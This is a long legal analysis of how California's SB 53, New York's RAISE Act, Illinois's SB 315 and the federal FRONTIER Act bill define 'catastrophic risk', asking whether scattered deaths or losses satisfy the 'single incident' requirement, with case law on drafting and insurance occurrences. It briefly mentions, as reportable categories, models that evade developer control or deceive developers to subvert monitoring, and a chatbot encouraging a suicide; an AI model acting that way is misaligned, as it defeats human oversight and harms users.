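# Scattered harms and the single-incident catastrophe threshold in frontier AI laws

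## What do frontier AI laws count as a catastrophe?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California enacted one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois had followed with nearly the same wording by July 2026. A bill in Congress would set similar rules nationwide. Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all four texts define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from "a single incident" and involve the model doing one of a few listed things.

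Those last conditions make some large harms hard to classify. Suppose an AI product contributes to 200 deaths in 200 homes over a year, each on a different date and in different circumstances. Suppose also that an attacker kills 51 people in a day with a nerve agent made with expert help from a model. The attack easily meets the definition, but it is doubtful whether the 200 deaths do.

### Three laws and a bill

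California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In its opening findings, the legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers it had in mind (*California SB 53*, 2025, the enacted text in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation).

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and negotiated amendments with lawmakers that moved it much closer to California's text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law takes effect on the same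 day as New York's, but the largest developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states and everywhere else.

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to a report that day (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A month later, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee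 would amend the bill and vote on it. He wanted to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 17, Saxena reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The parts of the definition

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, and a harm has to satisfy every part of it.

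The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer can have a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt, and most of the duties apply at that stage. The statute sets no probability above which a risk becomes material. Large developers write their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The risk has to come from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The same damage from a smaller model would not count. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

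The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The statute does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase plainly covers activity that is not the sole cause.

The casualty threshold is "more than 50" people, and the natural reading counts the dead and the seriously injured together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. The text doesn't define "serious injury", which will matter for psychological harm. The property threshold is separate. An event that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, since nothing in the text allows the two kinds of harm to be combined. Property means "tangible or intangible property", which includes assets that exist only as records. A separate provision excludes the loss of value of equity. This is sensible because a listed company can lose a billion dollars of market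 value in an afternoon, and without the exclusion that loss might count as a catastrophe.

The harm must also be one "arising from a single incident." The 200 deaths are four times the casualty threshold, but they may not qualify because no obvious common event caused them. SB 53 does not define "incident" either.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three listed things:

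- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list of conduct also excludes some sudden disasters from the statute. If engineers relied on a frontier model's faulty calculations for a bridge, and the bridge collapsed and killed 60 people, that single incident would have more than enough victims to qualify. It would still fall outside the definition, because it involved no weapon built by the model, no crime committed by it and no loss of control over it. A reader who looks only at the casualty figure will therefore overestimate the statute's reach.

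Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion mostly repeats a condition in the definition's main sentence.

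### Where the four texts differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the definition's structure but changes several details.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
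|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damaged or lost | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Comma before "arising from a single incident" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same as California | Same as California | Not publicly available; the same weapons plus cyber weapons |
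| Crimes listed, besides cyberattack | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Loss of equity value | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Theft of model weights is a reportable incident | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | Always |

The comma affects whether the single-incident requirement applies to deaths as well as property losses. The federal bill's addition of cyber weapons is a substantive change. Under the state laws, a cyberattack counts only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so they may not cover a criminal who closely directs a model while it writes destructive code. The federal bill could cover the same conduct through its weapons clause, which has no such condition.

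The bill also defines property slightly differently. The House drafters wrote that property "includes" tangible or intangible property, where the states wrote "means," and they put the equity exclusion inside the definition instead of in a separate provision. Unlike "means," "includes" usually leaves a definition open, but the difference seems to matter little here because it is hard to think of property that is neither tangible nor intangible.

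### Fifty people or a hundred, and whether fraud is on the list

Published summaries of these laws contradict one another on two points that matter for scattered harm.

New York's casualty threshold is "more than fifty people", set by an amending act that repeals the earlier version of the article and substitutes a new one. Pozza and colleagues, at the law firm Wiley, put the threshold at fifty in April 2026, but Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden three months later, put it at 100. That figure comes from the superseded version. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025), written while the original bill was waiting for the governor's signature, describes "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. It also lists a training cost of more than $100 million as one test for whether the bill would cover a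 model. Skadden's summary includes that cost test alongside a $500 million revenue threshold that only the amendment introduced, so it seems to have mixed the two versions.

The unsupervised crimes in the Illinois definition are murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense", exactly as in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists "fraud", but the word isn't in the Public Act. A late amendment can't explain the difference, because the firm was describing the bill as the legislature sent it to the governor, and the state published that same text as law. The firm was probably paraphrasing "theft by false pretense", but "fraud" is too broad, because theft by false pretense requires the deceiver to obtain someone's property and not all fraud does.

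Even the Wiley summary, which gets the number right, wrongly applies a condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to the evading-control clause. That condition comes from a different part of the New York act. The statutes are therefore a more reliable guide than summaries to whether a particular harm qualifies.

### What turns on the definition

The definition of a catastrophe determines what a developer has to study, write down and disclose. None of the three state laws fines a company for causing one.

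The main duty falls on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which SB 53 defines as the developer's protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". What the framework must cover therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. If damage to users' mental health falls outside the definition, a developer can omit it from the framework and still meet the statute's requirements.

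The same is true of the other disclosures. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. Developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. This rule does not cover misleading statements about other dangers, though those might break consumer protection law.

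Penalties in California reach one million dollars per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. New York and Illinois cap the penalty at one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones, and Illinois also penalizes failure to obtain the yearly independent audit. These sums are small for companies of this size, which may well worry more about the publicity from breaking their own frameworks.

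The definition also limits who gets special protection for speaking up. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act. An employee worried about a harm outside the definition, with no such violation to report, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the definition, which refers to foundation models and so has no computing cut-off for the model itself.

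A narrow definition of catastrophe leaves local governments in California more room to regulate. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That clause does not cover rules about other kinds of harm. Illinois went further and reserved all regulation of frontier models to the state.

The term "catastrophic risk" would matter even more in the federal bill. Licensed private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison would include any benefit, even small conveniences spread over millions of users, but only risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Small injuries spread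 over the same millions of users would not count unless they met that definition.

California has also made its definition of catastrophic risk harder to revisit than the rest of the statute. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois agencies may recommend changes to any part of their acts in their annual reports.

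### Incidents that need no fifty victims

Besides catastrophic risk, each law defines "critical safety incident", its term for the events that developers must report. California requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three require disclosure to a law enforcement or public safety authority within 24 hours.

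Only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", depends on the casualty and property thresholds. If someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the event is reportable if it results in even one death or bodily injury. Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable on the same condition. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, even if nobody was hurt. The deception must still demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which refers back to the main definition.

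The FRONTIER Act bill goes further and would make both stolen weights and loss of control reportable even if no one is killed or injured.

Loss of control is the trigger most relevant to the 200 deaths in 200 homes, because one death would be enough and the statutes do not explain what losing control of a model involves. A family might argue that a chatbot that encourages a suicide, contrary to its training, is out of control in the ordinary sense of the words. The developer would reply that the chatbot was running on the company's own servers and answering its user as designed, and that the company could have switched it off at any moment. I think most lawyers would side with the developer, because the statutes list loss of control alongside stolen weights and deceptive models.

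Legislators can write a reporting trigger that a single victim is enough to meet. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require large chatbot providers to report any "child safety incident", which can be the death or bodily injury of one minor. The bill also keeps the 50-person definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois law that Pritzker signed has no category for child safety incidents.

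### Scattered harm

The 200 deaths are an example of scattered harm, which consists of many separate injuries or losses across a large population, with no single event that causes them all. Mass fraud, damage to users' mental health and systematic discrimination can all take this form. Such harms can be large enough to meet the definition's billion-dollar threshold. For example, a fraud that took a little over $200 from each of five million people would exceed it.

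Such a harm must meet each element of the test. There must be enough victims or enough lost property, a frontier developer's activity must have materially contributed to the harm, the conduct must be on the list, and no exclusion can apply. The harm must also arise from a single incident, unless the wording of the sentence applies that requirement only to property loss and not to deaths and injuries.

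## Must all the deaths or losses come from one incident?

In the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the phrase "arising from a single incident" comes right after the billion-dollar property threshold, with no comma before it. The 50-person threshold comes earlier in the sentence.

The single-incident phrase could apply to both thresholds or only to the property threshold. If it applies only to property, the 200 deaths in 200 homes would not have to come from one incident. A foreseeable and material risk of those deaths would be a catastrophic risk as long as the developer's activity materially contributed to them. The same argument can be made in New York and Illinois, whose legislators copied the sentence without adding a comma.

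### The missing comma

California courts apply the last-antecedent rule to sentences like this. Under that rule, a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* notes the usual exception, that common sense may show the phrase applies to earlier words.

The Supreme Court of California applied the rule in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982). Robert White was a deputy sheriff whose work as a detective carried the rank of corporal and 5 percent extra pay. The department judged his performance deficient and sent him back to patrol, so he lost both. State law let officers appeal "punitive action", which it defined as dismissals, demotions, suspensions, pay cuts, written reprimands and "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" limited every item, so officers could not appeal a pay cut for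 poor work. The court unanimously disagreed and applied the phrase only to transfers.

The reasoning in *White* relied partly on punctuation. A comma before a qualifying phrase is evidence that the phrase applies to everything earlier in the list, and the statute in that case had no comma there. SB 53 has none before "arising" either. The FRONTIER Act bill from the U.S. House of Representatives does have one, so under the test in *White* its 50 deaths would clearly have to come from one incident. The federal bill is weak evidence for the property-only reading of SB 53. It suggests that drafters know how to write the stricter rule when they want it, but members of a different legislature introduced it ten months after SB 53 became law, and they may just as well have added the comma to correct a careless sentence.

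SB 53 also lacks a comma like the one that helped White. In his statute, a comma and the word "or" separated the item about transfers from the rest of the list, and the court took this as a sign that transfers were a separate category. The Supreme Court of California relied in the same way on a comma between "owner" and "agent" in an older case about notice to property owners. SB 53 has no comma between its thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, which makes it easier to read a phrase at the end as applying to both.

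Law firms' paraphrases of the Illinois law differ on whether the deaths must come from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine and Levi and colleagues both add a comma before "arising", so their versions require a single incident for deaths as well as property. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* uses a separate verb ("result in") for the property threshold, so the single-incident requirement applies only to property. These differences are probably accidental rather than deliberate legal interpretations, but a developer relying on a summary could get either rule.

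### Why the property-only reading probably fails

The statute requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" something on its list. "Involving" describes the incident, so the list applies only where the single-incident requirement applies. The main problem for the property-only reading is that if deaths need no single incident, they would count even without a weapon, crime or loss of control.

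The definition would then be far broader than anyone seems to have expected. It would cover the bridge collapse caused by a model's faulty calculations and, if the other conditions held, 51 deaths over several years from bad medical advice. Large developers would have to address all such risks in their frameworks.

That result isn't absurd, since a legislature could reasonably care more about lives than property and set a looser test for deaths. The requirements of foreseeability and material contribution would still protect developers from remote claims. But the property-only reading fits badly with the list of crimes, which includes murder and assault. Those two crimes would matter only if a model's commission of one led to more than a billion dollars in property loss, which would almost never happen. Courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect. In *White* this principle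 favored the narrow reading, because a written reprimand is already a punishment, so "written reprimand for purposes of punishment" would have been redundant. In SB 53 it favors applying the phrase to both thresholds.

The last-antecedent rule also doesn't apply when a phrase fits the earlier items as naturally as the last one. The court considered this exception in *People v. Corey* (1978), where the phrase was "regularly employed and paid as such". It declined to apply the phrase to city police officers. They are normally regularly employed, whereas deputy sheriffs and constables sometimes served irregularly. Deaths and property losses don't differ in this way. Both can arise from an incident, so it makes equal sense to require this of each.

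Courts also depart from the rule when the sense of the whole act requires it. The dangers named in SB 53's findings (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control) closely match the listed conduct. Biological attacks are feared mainly because they kill people, so it would be strange if the act counted help with them only when it led to property damage. The exclusions offer a little more support. One excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Legislators who excluded such a marginal case are unlikely to have meant to count deaths that involved none of the listed conduct. This argument is weaker because the exclusions would narrow the definition on either reading.

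New York courts would have less context, because the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mention catastrophic risks but leave out California's three examples. *White* also would not bind New York courts. The argument from murder and assault works equally well there, since the New York definition contains the same list.

An earlier New York text suggests that the drafters of these bills weren't using commas to show how far a phrase reached. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) preserves the version that lawmakers passed in June 2025. Its definition of "critical harm" set thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured or a billion dollars in damages, followed by the phrase "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's handling of a frontier model. No comma comes before "caused". A strict last-antecedent reading would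 apply that phrase only to the damages, so the deaths of 100 people would be a critical harm whether or not a developer had anything to do with them, which nobody could have intended.

Legislative staff in California also seem to have assumed that deaths had to come from an event. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for senators' final decision on the bill, described catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The description is loose because it omits serious injuries, and a court would give it little weight by itself. Given both the description and the wording of the definition, though, a court would probably require a single incident for deaths as well as for property losses.

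### From "series of cyberattacks" to "a single incident"

Earlier bills in California and New York were more open to adding up separate harms. The table gives the wording of each version.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Damage or loss | Wording on separate or combined harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 7, 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million | "A single incident or multiple related incidents", for cyberattacks only |
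| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "A cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None |
| SB 53 as amended July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as amended September 5, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "A single incident" |
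| RAISE Act amendment, introduced January 8, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "A single incident" |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on developers as well as disclosure requirements. The introduced version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), expressly allowed damage from related cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be added together. For crimes a model committed autonomously, it required only that the model cause at least $500 million of damage and did not mention incidents.

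The version the legislature passed in August 2024 kept this approach. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "multiple related incidents" with a "series of cyberattacks" and extended the cyberattack and crime provisions to mass casualties, a term it didn't define. It still had no incident requirement for crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, so losses from thousands of separate thefts could apparently have counted together if they resulted from the model's conduct.

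Both versions of SB 1047 also had a catch-all clause. The final one covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the listed harms. Scattered harm might have qualified even without an attack or a crime. This would have been hard to argue, because courts usually read a catch-all in light of the specific items before it, and some scattered harms, such as discrimination in hiring, are hard to describe as threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on the question.

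Wiener's next bill introduced a single-incident requirement, but a much broader one than the version later enacted. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the text of July 8, 2025 covered harm "arising from a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" that involved a dangerous capability. A year-long fraud with millions of victims would easily have counted as a "scheme". It would have been more debatable whether the 200 deaths formed a course of conduct, and they would still have had to involve one of the dangerous capabilities, which included committing serious or violent felonies with limited human intervention.

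The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed from the bill by September 5. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, after the July 8 text. The July 17 changes came the day after the committee approved a set of amendments. The committee's summary of those amendments covers matters such as audits, faster reporting and enforcement, but mentions no change to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the deletion more likely happened in September. The casualty threshold had already fallen from 100 to 50 by the September 2 version, according to the Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

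New York's act now has the same wording, but its June 2025 text had no single-incident requirement. Harm counted if a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it through a weapon or through criminal conduct by a model. The natural way to count was to add up all the harm from a model's release, over any period and across any number of victims. When lawmakers amended the act in 2026, they replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and this added the single-incident requirement.

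### What the deleted words show

When legislators delete words from a bill, courts often infer that they did not want the law to do what those words would have done. The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly from drafting history in a footnote to *White*. The police bill originally gave officers no right to a hearing. An amendment in April 1975 created one for dismissals, demotions and denials of promotion, and another in August 1976 extended it to the full list. The court found "implicit support" for a broad right in this expansion. SB 53 was instead narrowed during drafting, so the same method supports a narrow reading, under which a scheme or course of conduct should not be enough unless it also amounts to a single incident.

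The deleted wording also supports that inference. In July, the drafters listed schemes and courses of conduct alongside incidents, as though they were different. Wiener's 2024 bill called linked cyberattacks "multiple related incidents". Neither bill would have needed the extra words if a linked series already counted as one incident.

Most of the other changes to the definition between July and September also narrowed it. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the September text required the model's conduct to be a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The September text also replaced serious and violent felonies with murder and assault. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 broadened the definition, but the legislative analyses don't describe this as a trade for the stricter way of counting.

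They also give no other reason for deleting "scheme, or course of conduct". When the bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on September 11, the committee's analysis listed thirteen ways in which it had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". These included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. Another was "narrowing and refining various definitions", with the example of merging "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The deletion may belong under this heading, but the analysis never mentions it.

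The opposition's published arguments don't help answer this question. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in a letter quoted in the California Legislature analysis that the definition was "vague and overreaching". It objected specifically to the standard for likelihood and to the inclusion of models evading human control, but not to adding up harms from a scheme. The letter also discussed a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was not in the committee's July text, so the association may have been responding to a different draft.

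Alternatively, someone may have cut two near-synonyms just to shorten the sentence. Legal drafters often pile up such terms, as SB 53 still does with "oversight, intervention, or supervision". The committee members who reconsidered the bill had the new definition but no explanation of what had changed in this phrase. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, telling them that the bill had been "substantially amended" since July. With so many changes, it's hard to know whether the members who voted for the bill considered this one.

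Even if the deletion was deliberate, it suggests only that calling something a scheme is not enough to make it a single incident. A scheme could still be one. If a model broke into one bank in one night and emptied a million accounts, that would be a scheme with a million victims, and most people would also call it one incident. The deletion is stronger evidence against counting a fraud that reaches its victims separately over a year as a single incident, since the July wording would have been useful for that sort of case.

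New York's legislators first passed a text with no incident requirement and then adopted one that had it. They did not strike out words about schemes, so the inference is different there. A court should assume that the added words have some effect, and the most obvious one is to limit which harms count together. But New York was adopting most of California's statute, so the change is weak evidence of what its legislators thought about scattered harm in particular. A New York court might well look to California's history to find out what the borrowed phrase meant.

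### The instruction to read the act liberally

The best textual argument for a broader reading in California is a provision near the end of SB 53 that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." In its findings, the legislature calls for legislation to alert policymakers and the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release. Those purposes suit a broad reading because, if a model were contributing to hundreds of deaths, the public would benefit from knowing whether or not the deaths happened together.

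A developer could answer that the findings also call for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks. A targeted law can leave some serious harms to other statutes. The developer could also make the weaker argument that a law with penalties should be read strictly. That argument has limited force here because the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts against the state, is a rule of criminal law, and the penalties in SB 53 are civil.

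The liberal-construction clause can help a court choose between two meanings that the text allows, but a court can't use it to remove "single" or to put "scheme" back. It also gives little support to the property-only reading. That reading would free deaths from the list of conduct as well as from the single-incident requirement, and a purpose as general as transparency is a poor reason to discard most of the definition. The clause is more useful in a dispute over what counts as an incident, since the legislature left that word undefined.

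Such a dispute could reach court without the Attorney General bringing a penalty case, because SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition, again without the comma, and lets employees sue over retaliation. An employee in a safety role who was fired for warning about scattered deaths would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information disclosed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, not proof that the deaths were such a risk. The employee could argue that the undefined word and the instruction to read the act liberally made this belief reasonable, even if a court later preferred a narrower meaning. Whether a reasonable mistake about the law is enough for protection would be a separate question.

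New York's amended act has no liberal-construction clause, but it gives rulemaking power to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office could issue a rule on how to count incidents, as long as the rule is consistent with the statute. The New York State Senate text also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could arguably use this power to ask developers for information about scattered harms without first deciding whether those harms meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

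## When do many separate harms count as one incident?

If the single-incident requirement covers deaths as well as property losses, whether the 200 deaths in 200 homes count as one incident depends on the meaning of "incident", which is undefined. In ordinary speech, the word covers events as different as a stabbing and a reactor accident that makes people ill across a region for years.

### What California officials have said

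California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal for these reports and repeats some of the act's findings, but does not explain what an incident is or how to count incidents.

The office would struggle to settle the question by regulation. The enacted text in AGORA lets it adopt regulations that designate federal reporting rules for developers to follow instead of California's, but that power doesn't include defining "incident". The office may still have to take a position, because the public can file reports too. A group of bereaved families could report the 200 deaths as one incident and explain why they think it qualifies. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public,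 so it could also choose not to review the families' report. Starting in January 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and that information might show whether it groups related harms.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. Ziosi wrote it with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) called the single-incident standard ambiguous, asked whether it would cover the result of a design vulnerability, and predicted "endless litigation" over the act's vague definitions.

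In the meantime, developers have to interpret "incident" themselves. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that openly adopted a narrow reading would therefore probably avoid a penalty for stating it, even if a court later disagreed.

### The date of the incident

The act offers a small clue in requiring California's reporting mechanism to include "the date of the critical safety incident", in the singular. That wording fits an explosion better than the 200 deaths, which could fall on up to 200 different dates.

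The date requirement is weak evidence that an incident must be short. "Critical safety incident" also covers stolen model weights, and a thief might copy those over several weeks. A developer would presumably still file one report and enter the day the theft began. The act also lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so they could update it as an incident's effects emerge. The date requirement is better evidence that an incident needs an identifiable beginning, which would exclude ongoing harm across a population with no clear start, end or triggering event.

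### Counting causes and counting injuries

Courts have had much more practice at counting events in insurance disputes. A policy usually sets a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, and a limit, the most that the insurer will pay, for each "occurrence". A policyholder with many small losses wants them counted as one occurrence so that only one deductible applies, while one with a few enormous losses wants them counted separately so that several limits apply. Insurers also dispute the count among themselves, because treating many claims as one occurrence can reduce what the primary insurer pays and make it more likely that excess insurers, which cover losses above the primary insurer's limit, will have to contribute (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010).

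The simplest approach is the effects test, which counts each injury as a separate occurrence, so 250 injuries are 250 occurrences. According to a treatise chapter on vLex, many of the jurisdictions that first adopted the test have since switched to counting causes.

The effects test can't work for SB 53. If every victim were a separate incident, a nerve agent that killed 51 people in a subway station would not reach the threshold. Legislators who put "more than 50 people" and "a single incident" in the same sentence must have thought one incident could have many victims.

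Courts that use the cause test count the causes of the losses. California's leading case concerned thefts of diesel fuel that EOTT Energy kept at a plant in Paramount. Truck drivers pumped part of a load, disabled the fuel meters and filled the rest of the truck without paying. They did this 653 times in 11 months and took about 2.5 million gallons, worth $1.5 million. EOTT's policy had a $100,000 deductible for each occurrence, and no single theft was worth that much. The trial judge counted 653 occurrences, even assuming that the drivers had a common plan, so the insurer, Storebrand, owed nothing.

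The appeal court reversed that decision. Croskey (1996) held in *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* that claims "due to the same cause or a related cause" were a single loss with a single deductible. EOTT still had to prove at trial that an organized scheme existed and had caused the thefts.

Croskey supported the ruling with cases from around the country, and the ones about products are the closest to AI. One court had found a single occurrence when plaster developed pits in 28 homes, because the manufacturer's failure to warn about the plaster's limited uses caused all the damage. Another had treated repeated sales of defective paneling used in 1,400 vehicles as one occurrence. Courts had even counted an employer's pattern of discrimination as one occurrence, although it led to many claims over a long period.

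Storebrand's losing argument is also relevant because it concerned "incident", the word SB 53 uses. The company argued that "occurrence" just means "incident" or "event", and that neither word could describe 653 thefts by several drivers over 11 months. The court never said that "incident" could cover them. It held that "occurrence" could have a wider meaning in an insurance policy, partly because liability policies often define it to include repeated exposure to the same conditions. SB 53 has no such definition of "incident". The court also relied on a clause that treated "all claims" from one occurrence as one claim. SB 53 is more like the policy here, because it also provides for one incident harming many people.

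### Closely linked in time and space

In *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal narrowed the cause test. Burglars had emptied two vaults at a cannabis business in Oakland one night in June 2020, about 40 minutes apart. The business lost more than $2.5 million of stock and wanted to collect its $600,000 insurance limit twice. The court found one occurrence because the evidence pointed to a single coordinated raid.

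But the judges rejected the insurer's broader theory that the cause was the unrest in Oakland at the time. Under that theory, unrelated crimes across the city might have counted as one occurrence. To avoid a "limitless bundling of injuries", the judges required the cause to be so closely linked in time and space that an average person would see a single event.

Their opinion also describes two cases in which courts counted losses separately. In one, a thief posing as a customer stole from a jewelry store on many visits over three months, and the insurer could apply its deductible to each visit. In the other, a man angry about court rulings set fires at four courthouses. Three of the fires began within about an hour of one another, but the court counted four occurrences. Both policies had wording that favored separate counting, and neither court had evidence of a common plan.

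The 2024 formula is hard to reconcile with the fuel thefts in *EOTT*, which happened at one place but over most of a year. Yet the judges treated *EOTT* as the leading authority and said they were following it, so a lawyer can cite either case.

A brief cause can also produce injuries over a long period. Troutman's *California Insurance* summarizes a 2007 decision about a landslide that led to property damage and personal injury over several years. The court counted one occurrence and considered it irrelevant that the injuries extended over time.

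### New York's unfortunate-event test

New York courts first identify the incident that directly gave rise to the loss or liability. If there are several, the courts consider whether they were close in time and place and part of one unbroken chain of causes.

The approach goes back to a 1959 case about two walls that collapsed 50 minutes apart in adjacent buildings during unusually heavy rain. The same contractors had built both walls. New York's highest court counted two accidents because nothing suggested that the first collapse had led to the second.

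That court applied the test on a much larger scale in 2007. General Electric (GE) had sold turbines with asbestos insulation, and LexPlug's *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric Co* puts the number of work sites at more than 22,000. Individual workers' claims were often too small to reach GE's excess insurance, and a lower court had ruled that some excess insurers owed nothing on any claim that did not exceed $5 million. To group the claims, GE argued that everyone exposed to a particular product was part of one occurrence. Graffeo (2007), writing for a unanimous court in *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company*, rejected this argument because the workers had been exposed at different places and times and for different periods. Each worker's claim was therefore a separate occurrence.

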